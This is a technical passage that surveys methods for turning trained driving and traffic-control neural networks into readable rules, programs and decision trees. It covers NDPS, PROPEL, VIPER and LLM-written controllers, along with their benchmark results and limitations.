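### Information that the networks did not have

Yan and colleagues gave the rules two advantages that the networks did not have. To make the rules easier to write, they let them use any part of the simulation's state. They also tuned the numbers separately for each density where one setting did not suit all.

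Tuning a rule separately for each setting makes it less compact than it looks. The intersection tests cover 15 combinations of inflow, each with two phase lengths, so the rule that replaces the network's several thousand weights has 30 numbers, plus the instruction to look up the right pair. On the ring, the formula $C/22-7.5$ might replace the list of target speeds, but somebody still has to supply $C$.

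Knowing the circumference lets a car following the ring rule keep the same target speed during a wave. A car limited to the network's inputs, which do not include the circumference, could use its own headway instead of $C/22$, making its target speed its headway minus 7.5. The two versions agree in uniform flow, but in a wave the headway keeps changing, and the target changes with it. A car that followed this target closely would slow down and speed up much as the human drivers do, and could pass the wave on.

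The response would have to be slower, or the car would have to average its headway over time, which a memoryless network cannot do. Either way, the rule would no longer be "hold one speed". Yan and colleagues did not test a version with local inputs, but the near tie on the ring shows that their network lost little by having to adjust to the circumference without receiving it as an input.

At the bottleneck, the rule's main idea depends less on the extra information. The network's inputs are enough to determine whether the next car in the other lane is automated, and so whether to wait. Only the switch at 2,200 cars an hour depends on the traffic flow, which the network does not receive. The flow is a setting in the simulation, but on a real road an upstream detector would have to measure it.

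Vinitsky and colleagues found that outflow fell by roughly 5 per cent when a network did not receive the number of cars in the bottleneck. To measure how much performance is lost by using one policy for all conditions, they also compared a network trained on random shares of automated cars between 5 and 40 per cent with networks trained for a single share.

With one set of inputs, the general network let through 100 fewer cars an hour than separately trained networks at a share of 5 per cent but 250 more at high shares, so separate training did not guarantee a better result. By contrast, when a separate grid search picks the best number for a given rule at each density, the rule scores at least as well in the tuning runs as it would with one number for all densities.

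### A proposal to automate the step

In their conclusion, Yan and colleagues propose an automatic method to distil trained neural networks into derived policies. The method would build the rules from behaviours that several road networks share. The two they name are convergence to a fixed speed, which they found on both rings and the figure eight, and waiting for a desired condition, which they found on the figure eight and at the bottleneck, the ramp and the intersection.

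These two blocks already cover all six road networks, but the rules differ mostly in their conditions. An automated car may wait for an automated neighbour, a clear highway or a green phase. A library that contained only "wait until..." would leave out the condition, which is the hardest part to write. An automatic method would also need a list of quantities to try in the condition, and choosing that list again requires some idea of what the neural network responds to. If the method distilled the neural networks in the usual sense, it would select rules for their agreement with the network, which the manual procedure never measured.

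Nobody appears to have carried out the proposal in this form for automated cars in mixed traffic. Later work on such traffic has mostly trained more capable networks. In *Optimizing Efficiency of Mixed Traffic through Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one policy for intersections and roundabouts of many shapes and built a benchmark of 444 scenarios from 20 countries. They compared the policy with traffic lights, uncontrolled traffic and other learned policies, but extracted no rules from it. A policy that works on so many roads would be a good place to look for shared building blocks.

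In *CoMAL*, Yao, Da and colleagues (2024) obtained readable rules for the ring, the figure eight and a merge from large language models. The models work out a strategy through dialogue, assign roles to the automated cars and then set three IDM values for each car: desired speed, maximum acceleration and minimum spacing. On the figure eight, their strategy was to form a queue with one leader, much like the line that the trained network forms, although they had no trained network to imitate. The models started with stored driving experiences and handmade instructions, which may have influenced the strategy.

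Other researchers have let language models write and improve control programs directly, so again there is no network to explain. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for control tasks in general in *Code Evolution for Control*, and *EvolveSignal* (2025) describes a search for programs that compute fixed signal timings from traffic data. The signal programs in *EvoSignal* (2026) are closer to the idea of building blocks because they consist of connected modules, such as one that extracts traffic features and one that ranks the possible green phases.

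The work closest to the proposal is on traffic signals. In *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from trained networks and search for a short formula that scores each possible green phase. The signal then shows the phase with the highest score. As in the manual procedure, some numbers are local. All intersections share the formula, but each has its own small bonus or penalty for each phase.

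They also tested different criteria for selecting formulas during the search. The table gives averages over 175 combinations of network type, road layout and traffic flow.

| Criterion for selecting the formula | Travel time compared with the network | Same phase as the network |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the network | 14% longer | 68% of decisions |
| Both, with equal weight | 8% shorter | 64% |
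| Travel time | 13% shorter | 55% |

Results vary widely between cases, but on average the formulas that agreed most with the networks controlled traffic worst. The last row is the closest match to the approach of Yan and colleagues, who tuned their rules for performance alone. Even that row may overstate how closely a derived policy would agree with its network, because Xie and colleagues still fitted the local bonuses and penalties to the network's choices.

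Using one formula for several road layouts lowered the agreement further for every type of network. For one type, agreement fell from 71 to 60 per cent, although the formula's average travel times were still shorter than the network's.

A rule can also agree often with a network it was not extracted from. At one intersection in Hangzhou, the formula chose the same phase as the network 93 per cent of the time. MaxPressure, which engineers designed without reference to this network, matched the network's choice 81 per cent of the time. But its average travel time was 104 seconds, compared with 86 for the network and 84 for the formula.

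## Programs found by search: imitating a racing network with readable code

For a derived policy, a person chooses the form of the rule, and a grid search sets one or two numbers in it. A computer can also search for the form if someone first defines which rules count as readable. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, did this in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. They trained a network to drive a car, then searched for a short program that would take similar actions.

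The car drives alone on the track, so it has no traffic waves to smooth and no human drivers to respond to. But it has 29 sensors, far too many for a response map, and it has to steer as well as accelerate.

### A grammar of allowed programs

A programmatic policy is a policy written as a short program in a restricted language. A grammar called a sketch defines that language by listing the pieces a program may contain and how they may fit together. Verma and colleagues based their racing sketch on PID control, which extends the PI scheme from the ring-road experiment.

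The addition is a derivative term, which responds to how fast the reading is changing. Three numbers set the strengths of the proportional, integral and derivative terms.

In slightly simplified notation, the sketch is:

```
P = target - latest reading
I = sum of (target - reading) over the last five readings
D = previous reading - latest reading
C = c1*P + c2*I + c3*D
B = c0 + c1*sensor_1 + ... + ck*sensor_k > 0,   or   B and B,   or   B or B
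E = C,   or   if B then E else E
```

A program is anything that E can produce. The simplest is a single PID controller, C. The next simplest tests a condition, B, and uses one controller if it holds and another if it doesn't. Either controller can be replaced by another test, and the experiments allowed up to five nested tests. The search has to find the sensors, the conditions and all the numbers. The terms I and D use earlier readings, which gives the programs a short memory.

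### Neurally Directed Program Search

The obvious method would be to race many programs and keep the fastest. The trouble is that a slightly altered program may drive into a wall, so the reward jumps about and gives the search little guidance. Distance from a good driver's actions is a smoother measure. Verma and colleagues therefore used a trained network as the model to imitate, in a method they call Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS):

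1. Train a network to drive the track. Verma and colleagues used Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (DDPG), a reinforcement learning method for continuous actions.
2. Let the network drive a lap, and record the sensor readings and its action at each step.
3. List templates, which are programs with blanks in place of the numbers, giving priority to short ones. Fill in the blanks so that each program's actions come close to the recorded ones. Race the closest programs and keep the one with the highest reward.
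4. Let the current program drive a lap and record its sensor readings. For each reading, compute the action that the network would have taken, and add the pair to the records.
5. Make variants of the program by removing parts and regrowing them from the sketch. Fit their numbers to the enlarged records and keep the variant closest to the network.
6. Race that variant. If the reward has improved, return to step 4. Otherwise stop.

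The distance in steps 3 and 5 is

$$d(e_N, e) = \sum_{h \in H} \lVert e(h) - e_N(h) \rVert$$

where $H$ is the set of recorded sensor histories, $e(h)$ the program's action and $e_N(h)$ the network's. Bayesian optimisation fills in the blanks. It uses the results of earlier trials to predict which numbers are worth trying next.

NDPS therefore selects programs for both fidelity to the network and performance. In each round, it keeps the variant that agrees most closely with the network, and it uses reward to determine where the search starts and when it stops. If two programs' lap times differ by less than a second, it returns the one with fewer tests, which is easier to read.

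### Why the program has to drive during the search

Step 4 comes from dataset aggregation, or DAgger, an imitation learning method by Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell. Without this step, the records would cover only situations that the network gets into. If the network never drifts towards a wall, the records contain no example of how to steer away from one. An imitator that drifts a little would then have nothing to copy and would probably drift further, soon reaching situations unlike any in the records.

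A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the imitator takes a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step of the network's own lap, and that in the worst case it never recovers and pays a cost of 1 at every later step. An error at step $t$ of $T$ then costs $T-t$, and the expected total is about

$$\varepsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon T^2$$

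With dataset aggregation, $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations that the imitator itself reaches. If a single wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total when the network drives afterwards, the total is at most about $u\,\varepsilon T$. For a lap of 3,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, the first formula gives 450. The second gives 3 if the network could recover from any error within ten steps ($u = 10$).

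The bound helps only if the imitator can achieve a low error rate in its own situations, which no theorem guarantees for a short program. In the racing experiments, though, the step was indispensable. Verma and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and gave each search twelve hours:

| Driver | Lap on the easy track, CG-Speedway-1 | Lap on the hard track, Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
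| Program from the full search | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program without any tests | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program found without a network | 2:07.09 | none |
| Search without step 4 | none | none |
| Search without the sketch | none | none |

"None" means the search found no program that could finish the race. The sketch was as necessary as dataset aggregation, so a good part of the result comes from the researchers' decision to search for PID controllers.

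### Slower, steadier and harder to disturb

The program took 13 per cent longer than the network on the easy track and 45 per cent longer on the hard one, but it steered more gently. The standard deviation of its steering actions was 0.13 on the easy track and 0.25 on the hard one, compared with 0.60 and 0.90 for the network. Standard deviation measures how widely the steering varies, not how abruptly, but a plot of the steering over part of a race shows the network swinging between extremes while the program makes small corrections.

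Verma and colleagues then simulated faulty sensors by blocking engine speed and the car's position across the track. These are the two sensors the program depends on, so the test seems to favour the network. At a blocking probability of 50 per cent, the program still drove 1,976 m on the easy track and 1,477 m on the hard one before crashing, while the network drove 21 m and 71 m. At 90 per cent, the program drove 200 m and 287 m, and the network no more than 20 m on either track.

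### Reading the acceleration program

The program that Verma and colleagues print in their main text controls the accelerator on the hard track. With `sum5` for a sum over the last five readings, it is:

```
if 0.001 - TrackPos > 0 and 0.001 + TrackPos > 0:
    accel = 3.97*(0.44 - RPM) + 0.01*sum5(0.44 - RPM) + 48.79*(previous RPM - RPM)
else:
    accel = 3.97*(0.40 - RPM) + 0.01*sum5(0.40 - RPM) + 48.79*(previous RPM - RPM)
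```

`TrackPos` is 0 in the middle of the track and −1 or 1 at its edges. The condition in the first line is true only if the value lies between −0.001 and 0.001. On a track 10 m wide, the car would have to be within 5 mm of the centre line.

The second line applies in that narrow strip. It is a PID controller that brings the engine speed, on a scale from 0 to 1, towards 0.44. The last line applies everywhere else and is identical except that its target is 0.40.

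Suppose the car is off the centre line and the engine speed is steady at 0.30. The proportional term is $3.97 \times 0.10 \approx 0.40$, the integral term adds only 0.005, and the derivative term is zero. If the engine speed has instead just risen from 0.295 to 0.30, the derivative term subtracts 0.24, so the car accelerates much less. The integral term is so small that deleting it would probably make no noticeable difference.

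The program therefore almost always acts as a single PID loop on engine speed, like cruise control. The steering program is another PID loop, without any tests, that brings `TrackPos` back to 0. Together they use two of the 29 sensors, and neither sensor shows a bend ahead. The car nearly always has to travel slowly enough for the worst corner, which probably explains why it loses so much more time on the hard track. The program for the easy track has the same form but a higher target, 0.60.

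The program for the easy track doesn't need the test for the centre line. The strip there is ten times narrower still, and a program without tests was only 0.04 seconds slower. On the hard track, the version without tests was about six seconds slower, which is surprising for a condition that should hardly ever hold. That version came from a separate search, so its other numbers may be worse. Or the steering loop may settle the car almost exactly in the middle on a long straight, so that the test works as a crude detector of straights, where a higher speed is safe. Counting how often the condition holds during a lap would show which explanation is right.

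### What the proofs cover

A short formula also allows proofs about every possible input. Verma and colleagues used automatic tools to prove that if the engine-speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total over a short window, the acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. A reader can nearly reproduce this bound by hand. The change in the readings contributes at most $(3.97 + 48.79) \times 0.006 \approx 0.32$. The test for the centre line can also switch between the two targets, which adds $3.97 \times 0.04 \approx 0.16$, for a total of 0.48.

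For steering, the paper reports a bound of 0.11 under the same condition on track position. The steering programs it prints do not seem to satisfy this bound. One multiplies the latest change in `TrackPos` by 49.98, so a jump of 0.005 after steady readings would change the steering by 0.25. The proof may concern a differently scaled version. In any case, nobody could check such a bound by hand for the network, which has three layers of 600 units plus other layers. The verification tools of the time could not handle it in reasonable time either.

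A second proof shows that the acceleration stays between −54.53 and 53.03 for all realistic sensor readings. These bounds are wide mainly because of the derivative term, which would reach 48.79 if the engine went from full speed to a standstill in one step. The simulator clips all actions to a much narrower range, and Verma and colleagues remark that the bounds are not very useful there.

### PROPEL: keeping the network close to the program

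NDPS imitates a network that has already been trained, and nothing in that training makes the network easy to imitate. If the network brakes for a bend it detects 100 m ahead, a program made of two PID loops on engine speed and track position cannot copy it, however long the search runs. The representation gap is the program language's inability to express what the network does.

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the gap by changing the training. Their method, PROPEL, starts from a program $\pi$ and adds a small correction from a neural network $f$:

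$$h(s) = \pi(s) + \lambda f(s), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

Each round has two steps. The first holds the program fixed and trains the network by ordinary policy gradients, so that the combined policy $h$ drives better than the program alone. The second searches for a new program that imitates $h$, using dataset aggregation as in NDPS, and this program replaces the old one in the next round. Because $\lambda$ keeps the correction small, the combined policy stays close to a policy the language can express. NDPS amounts to a single imitation step from a network trained without this constraint.

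Verma and colleagues also proved that imperfect imitation does not accumulate from round to round. After $T$ rounds, the average cost of the programs exceeds that of the best possible program by an amount of the order of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{T} + \epsilon} + \beta$$

where $\sigma$ and $\beta$ measure the noise and the bias in the gradient estimates and $\epsilon$ is the error of the imitation step. With $M$ practice runs of $H$ steps each, dataset aggregation brings $\epsilon$ down to a term proportional to $H/M$ plus one that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{M}$. The proofs assume that the cost is a convex function of the policy, and the result for a finite number of runs also assumes that programs are differentiable in their numbers. A program with tests is not, so the theorems explain why the method is sensible but do not guarantee a fast lap.

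The table gives the median lap time in seconds over 25 training runs per track and, in brackets, the share of runs that ended in a crash.

| Track | Hand-written PID program | Network | NDPS | PROPEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track, 3,186 m | 313 (0%) | 79 (24%) | 108 (24%) | 94 (4%) |
| E-Road, 3,260 m | 323 (0%) | 90 (28%) | 127 (28%) | 119 (4%) |
| Aalborg, 2,588 m | 244 (0%) | 101 (40%) | 163 (40%) | 147 (12%) |
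| Ruudskogen, 3,274 m | 340 (0%) | crash (68%) | crash (68%) | 125 (16%) |
| Alpine 2, 3,774 m | 403 (0%) | crash (92%) | crash (92%) | 257 (16%) |

PROPEL's programs were faster than those from NDPS and crashed less often. On the two hardest tracks, most of the networks never learned to finish a lap. NDPS can only imitate these networks, so it failed exactly as often.

PROPEL's reliability comes partly from its starting point. The runs in the table started from the hand-written program in the second column, which was extremely slow but never crashed. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from trained networks instead, it failed on several tracks.

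### Do programs generalise better than networks?

In 2018, Verma and colleagues tested their programs and networks on four tracks that neither had trained on. The programs finished all four, while the networks crashed on every one. Researchers have often cited such results as evidence that programs inherently generalise better than networks.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected a simpler cause. The programs drive more slowly, and a slow car is more likely to get round an unfamiliar bend. To test this, they trained new networks with a reward that favours caution:

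$$r = \beta V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|$$

$V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ the angle between the car and the track, and $d$ the distance from the centre line. The original reward has $\beta = 1$, and the cautious one has $\beta = 0.5$. For a car pointing straight along the track, the reward is $V(\beta - |d|)$. If $d$ is 1 at the edge of the track, the original reward increases with speed anywhere on the road. The cautious reward increases with speed only in the middle half of the road, and further out the car gains by slowing down.

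| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| CG Track 2 | 1:40 | crash at 1,608 m | 1:48 | 76% of the 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crash at 1,902 m | 1:54 | 69% of the 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | crash at 1,688 m | 3:13 | all 4 |
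| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crash at 3,232 m | 2:46 | all 4 |

Most of the cautious networks that had learned their training track also finished the unseen ones, which suggests that speed made the difference, not the representation. These networks were still faster than the programs on Aalborg and both of its test tracks.

The percentages leave out the networks that never learned to complete their training track, which were 17 of 30 on the easy track and 11 of 15 on the hard one. When these failures are included, only a third of the networks could finish CG Track 2. Program search has the same drawback if it needs a working network to imitate.

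The evidence from the hard track is also weak. If a cautious network had an even chance of finishing an unseen track, all four would still succeed one time in sixteen. Rajabpour and colleagues took the figures for the original reward from the 2018 article instead of retraining those networks, so other differences in training may have contributed to the result.

A complete test would also require faster programs. Rajabpour and colleagues expect that programs better optimised for their training track would stop generalising, but they did not test this. The PROPEL results offer some indirect support. Verma and colleagues raced each track's programs and networks on the other four tracks, which gives 20 combinations. The programs usually finished in ten of them and the networks in two. But eight of the combinations involve networks from Ruudskogen and Alpine 2, most of which could not finish a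 lap even on the track they were trained on. In the other twelve, the programs usually finished in only five and the networks in two.

Programs trained on the two fast tracks, G-Track and E-Road, finished on each other's track but crashed on all three harder ones. Those trained on the three harder tracks finished in eight of twelve cases, but they were slow. A program trained on Aalborg took 201 seconds on G-Track, compared with 94 for one trained on G-Track. The fast programs' crashes suggest that the representation alone does not make a policy general.

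The number of inputs may also matter. The racing programs use two sensors and the networks use 29, any of which may happen to correlate with the right action on the training track. Rajabpour and colleagues found that this mattered in Karel, a set of tasks in which a simulated robot moves around a grid. Earlier networks that received the whole grid were trained on small grids and failed completely or almost completely on grids of 100 by 100 cells. A simple network that received only the neighbouring cells and its own last action solved four of the five tasks perfectly on the large grids. Nobody seems to have trained a racing network on only engine speed and track position, which would separate the effect of the inputs from that of the car's speed.

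### Getting out of a parking space

The third task that Rajabpour and colleagues revisited comes from Jeevana Priya Inala and colleagues, who in 2020 represented a driving policy as a state machine. A state machine has a few modes, each with a fixed action, and conditions for switching between them. To leave a parking space between two cars, for example, the car drives forwards and to the left until the car in front is too close, then backwards and to the right until the car behind is too close. It repeats this until it is clear of the car in front, then straightens up and stops. The current mode serves as memory, so the car can act differently at the same distances from the other cars.

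A learning procedure finds these machines without a trained network. It first searches for good sequences of actions, penalizing those that a state machine could not reproduce, and then fits the machine's modes and conditions to them. Like PROPEL's small correction, the penalty is meant to keep the teacher's behavior close to what the student can imitate.

Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 networks with gaps of 12 to 13.5 units between the parked cars, then tested them with gaps of 11 to 12. They tried each policy from 100 starting positions.

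| | State machines | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, training gaps | 26% | 86% |
| Successful attempts, narrower gaps | 16% | 18% |
| Policies that never failed, training gaps | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Policies that never failed, narrower gaps | 2 of 30 | none |

The networks' performance fell far more than the state machines' when the gap narrowed, but the networks still succeeded slightly more often. However, the only policies that solved the harder version from every starting position were state machines. Somebody who could train 30 policies and keep the best would therefore choose a state machine, while somebody who had to use the first one trained would have little reason to prefer either.

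### Language models that write the program

The racing search failed without a sketch, and writing a sketch requires already knowing roughly what a good controller looks like. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) describes language models as an alternative to both hand-designed languages and sketches. These models can propose plausible programs in ordinary Python. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) places this approach in the same line of work as NDPS, with a language model replacing the hand-designed method of generating candidate programs.

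*ADRD* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses three language models to write a driving program for a simulated highway. One describes driving tactics in words, a second turns them into a Python function, and a third uses collision reports to determine whether the tactic or the code was at fault. With four lanes and normal traffic, the resulting program drove safely for 25 seconds on average, compared with 11 for a network trained by reinforcement learning. In the densest traffic, the figures were 14 and 6 seconds. The network was a weak baseline because it had trained for only 90,000 steps, compared with six million for the small ring-road network of Wu and colleagues.

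The programs also became less readable as the task got harder. In a separate test with lighter traffic and an aggressive driving style, Zeng and colleagues drew the code as decision trees. As traffic density rose from 0.75 to 1.25 on the simulator's scale, the tree grew from 10 to 34 levels deep. A person can follow any single path through 34 tests, but can hardly predict the car's behaviour from the whole tree.

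*Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) automated a process similar to the one Yan and colleagues used to write their derived policies. A language model receives the code of earlier programs and images of how they drove, identifies what went wrong and writes a revised version. The search keeps the best 16 programs after each round. In a simple car-racing game, the programs performed about as well as a network trained with a standard reinforcement learning method. The code does not describe a network's policy, because the images show the programs' own driving.

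In *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes driving programs for the CARLA city simulator while another writes traffic situations in which they fail. The final policy is a set of programs, with a probability for each, and the car draws one at the start of every trip. In an unfamiliar town it completed 71 per cent of trips without an infraction, compared with 62 per cent for the latest program alone. Using several programs makes the policy somewhat less readable, because predicting a trip requires reading them all and knowing which one the car has drawn.

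Language models write a program's structure more reliably than they choose its numbers, so Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, have the model write the structure and fit the numbers separately. For simulated walking and running, the model writes formulas for useful quantities, and a random search finds the weights that turn them into motor commands. NDPS also separates templates from numbers, but it fits the numbers to a network's actions instead of the reward, which *Code to Control* uses. When Ahmed and colleagues changed the physics of the game Flappy Bird, refitting only the numbers restored full performance in three of the five cases where the original program had failed. No choice of numbers helped when they reversed gravity, because the program needed a different structure.

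Programs written to maximize reward do not always score as well as neural networks. Guo and colleagues report that their evolved programs earned a lower average reward than neural policies but did better on safety measures.

For driving from camera images in complex traffic, recent work keeps the network and adds code around it. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines existing driving networks with a library of explicit skills, such as passing an obstacle or timing a merge. A skill may set the speed while the network continues to steer. Coding agents study records of past drives and rewrite the skills and the rules for combining them, while the networks' weights stay fixed. On one widely used benchmark, the success rate of a network called AutoMoT rose from 75 to 93 per cent, although the agents had used drives from that benchmark to improve the code. On Longest6, which the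 agents had not used, AutoMoT's driving score rose from 25 to 52 out of 100. The system ran the network on fewer than 29 per cent of the control steps there, and otherwise relied on earlier network outputs or the explicit skills.

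## Decision trees as driving policies: distilled from a network or trained directly

A decision tree has the same structure as the racing programs, which consisted of nested tests with a formula at the end of each path. Each test compares a reading with a threshold, for example "gap greater than 8 m", and the result determines which branch to follow. The path ends at a leaf, which holds a fixed action or a small formula. A policy in this form is called a tree policy. A tree with 16 leaves has 15 tests, but if it is balanced, each decision uses only four of them.

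Researchers can distil a tree policy from a trained network by fitting a tree to the network's actions. They can also train a tree directly with reinforcement learning, which leaves no network to explain. Saulières counts 17 works that distil trees and ten that learn them directly, although readability was not a goal in four of those ten.

Only distillation extracts rules from a trained network. Direct training is an alternative because a carmaker could install a tree that drives as well as a network, without having to check how faithfully it reproduces one. But direct training doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use.

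### VIPER: weighting mistakes by their cost

Ordinary tree fitting counts every disagreement with the network equally, although accelerating towards a stationary car is a far worse mistake than braking on an empty road. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, proposed a method called VIPER that takes the difference into account. It uses $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect if the car takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the network drives from then on. $V(s)$ is the same quantity when the network also chooses the first action. Each state gets the weight

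$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the cost of the worst possible mistake there. The method then works as follows:

1. Let the network drive, and record the states and its actions.
2. Draw a training set from the records, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. Fit a tree to this set with CART, a standard algorithm that chooses the tests one at a time.
4. Let the tree drive, extend the records by dataset aggregation, as in the racing search, and return to step 2.
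5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performed best.

The weights are new. If the worst mistake lowers the expected return by 0.2 on an empty road and by 20 behind a stationary car, one record from behind the car counts as much as a hundred from the empty road. A small tree will then use its few leaves where mistakes are serious.

Bastani and colleagues proved that the average loss from the tree's choices, over the states the tree itself reaches, adds up exactly to how much less reward it earns than the network. But as with the racing programs, no theorem guarantees a good result, because the loss for trees is not convex.

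Many driving networks, including those of Yan and colleagues, were trained with policy gradients and have no $Q$. For these networks, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action. If a network brakes with probability 0.99 and otherwise accelerates, the two logarithms differ by 4.6. At probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, they differ by only 0.4. VIPER thus uses this difference to estimate how much a mistake matters, which may be misleading, because a network can also give one action a very high probability when the choice matters little.

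VIPER needs a short list of actions to compare, and the cars in Yan and colleagues' study have one. *MAVIPER* (2022) adapts the method to settings with several agents, such as roads with several automated cars. It is the only one of the 17 works on distilled trees that Saulières lists to cover several agents.

A small tree cannot represent every policy that a network can, and weighting the training data does not change this. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) gives this limitation as a reason for training trees directly.

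### A cruise-control network as eight rules

*Interpreting Data of Reinforcement Learning Agent Controller* (Nageshrao, Jales Costa and Filev, 2020), a patent application, describes how engineers at Ford distilled a network for adaptive cruise control into if-then rules. Four times a second, the network receives the distance to the car ahead, the relative speed and the controlled car's previous acceleration, and returns an acceleration between −2 and 2 m/s². Its reward gave equal weight to matching the speed of the car ahead, keeping a set time gap (1.5 seconds in the worked example) and changing the acceleration gently. The network has two hidden layers of 64 units and about 4,500 weights and biases.

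To obtain the rules, a program sorted the recorded situations into eight clusters and fitted a linear formula to the network's output in each. With all inputs scaled from 0 to 1, one of the rules is:

```
if distance is near 0.36 and relative speed is near 0.30
   and previous acceleration is near 0.85:
    acceleration = 7.79*distance - 12.11*relative speed + 2.57*previous acceleration
```

Each rule has three centres, three widths and three coefficients, so the whole set has 72 numbers. Unlike the leaves of a tree, the rules overlap. Each applies to a degree $\tau_i$, which falls off along a bell curve with distance from the rule's centre, and the car's acceleration is the weighted average of the eight formulas:

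$$a = \frac{\sum_i \tau_i\, y_i}{\sum_i \tau_i}$$

This makes the output smooth, but it also makes a single rule misleading when read alone. In the rule above, the car accelerates more as the distance grows. In another rule, centred close by at 0.29, 0.28 and 0.79, the coefficient for distance is −2.46, so the car accelerates less as the distance grows. Three of the eight formulas have this unexpected negative sign. The blended output may still rise with distance, because the weights of the rules also change with distance, but a reader would have to calculate it to find out.

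The coefficient for the previous acceleration is positive in all eight rules and accounts for much of their output. If 0 and 1 on the scale stand for −2 and 2 m/s², the car at the centre of the printed rule has been accelerating at 1.40 m/s², and the formula gives 1.36 m/s². On that scale, the result at the centre of five of the eight rules is within about 0.2 m/s² of the previous acceleration. A rule that repeated the previous acceleration would therefore often agree with this network too, at least over a quarter of a second.

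Nageshrao and colleagues give no figure for how closely the rules match the network. They report that the network kept a steadier distance than the IDM and accelerated more smoothly than another standard car-following formula, but these results are only for the network.

### High agreement and missed emergencies

A second Ford network, for highway driving, chooses among eight actions, such as maintaining speed, braking hard or changing lanes. In *Explaining Deep Learning Models Through Rule-Based Approximation and Visualization*, Soares, Angelov and colleagues collected about 257,000 of its decisions in simulation and fitted rules of the form "if the situation resembles any of these examples, take this action". They also reported how often the rules agreed with the network. The full rule set has 4,443 examples. Merging neighbouring examples with the same action reduced them to 81, few enough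 to draw as small pictures of cars on a road.

The table compares both sets with an ordinary decision tree. The first column and the last row are calculated from the published figures.

| | Always "maintain" | Decision tree | 81 examples | 4,443 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement over all decisions | 85% | 97.0% | 97.9% | 98.9% |
| Agreement on hard braking | 0% | 82.3% | 81.5% | 94.3% |
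| Average over the eight actions | 12.5% | 86.4% | 86.0% | 91.3% |

The network maintained its speed in 85 per cent of the records, so a rule that always maintained speed would score 85 per cent. The two shorter versions look almost perfect in the first row, but they miss nearly one in five hard-braking decisions. The rules recognised 94 per cent of the hard-braking decisions when they used the seven most informative readings for each action, but only 49 per cent when they used all 20 readings.

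Soares and colleagues tested the rules only on states from the network's own drives and did not let them control the car.

The imbalance between common and rare actions also makes it risky to prune a finished tree, that is, to cut off branches to make it shorter. Some cuts are safe. If both leaves below a test give the same action, removing the test doesn't change how the car drives. CART often leaves such pairs because it may separate states where the network nearly always maintains speed from states where it usually does. The trees can probably be improved further, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than those from plain dataset aggregation, still do not offer the best trade-off between size and performance.

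Any other pruning changes the driving, so the way the loss is measured matters. Hard braking makes up 1.8 per cent of the highway records. If a tree copied the network perfectly, pruning it by overall agreement could remove every hard-braking leaf and lower agreement by less than two percentage points. Measured with VIPER's weights, the same cut would show a large loss, as it should.

### Chattering and limit cycles

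A network can output any acceleration within its limits. A tree with a fixed action at each leaf can output only as many accelerations as it has leaves, so it needs many leaves to imitate a smooth controller. For example, four numbers define a linear controller whose three inputs contribute equally to an acceleration between −2 and 2 m/s². A tree that stays within 0.1 m/s² of this controller everywhere needs at least $20^3 = 8{,}000$ leaves, compared with 20 for a controller with one input, because each leaf can cover only a small box of situations.

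A short tree therefore has to drive with a few coarse steps. *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (2020) distilled a car-following network that had only two actions, accelerating or braking at 1 m/s². The resulting tree has two nonlinear rules, one of which amounts to this:

```
if the car ahead is close:                           brake
else if v > 1.829 * sqrt(previous acceleration):     accelerate
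else:                                                brake
```

Here `v` is the leader's speed minus the car's own. The readings are rescaled, apparently to run from 1 to 2, so a previous acceleration of 1 means the car has just braked, and 2 means it has just accelerated.

Suppose the car has fallen far behind and has just braked. The threshold is 1.83, so the car accelerates if `v` is in the top sixth of its range, meaning the leader is pulling away fast. At the next step, the previous acceleration is 2 and the threshold rises to 2.59, above the maximum value of `v`, so the car has to brake however fast the leader is pulling away. While this rule applies, the car cannot accelerate twice in a row.

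This is chattering, rapid switching between actions on either side of the one needed. Some chattering is unavoidable when a policy has only two actions, as with the hand-written target-speed rule for the ring road.

A delay turns chattering into a slower oscillation called a limit cycle. Suppose a tree accelerates at 0.5 m/s² below a target speed and brakes at 0.5 m/s² above it, and the engine and brakes respond half a second late. The car overshoots the target by 0.25 m/s in each direction, and the cycle keeps repeating every two seconds.

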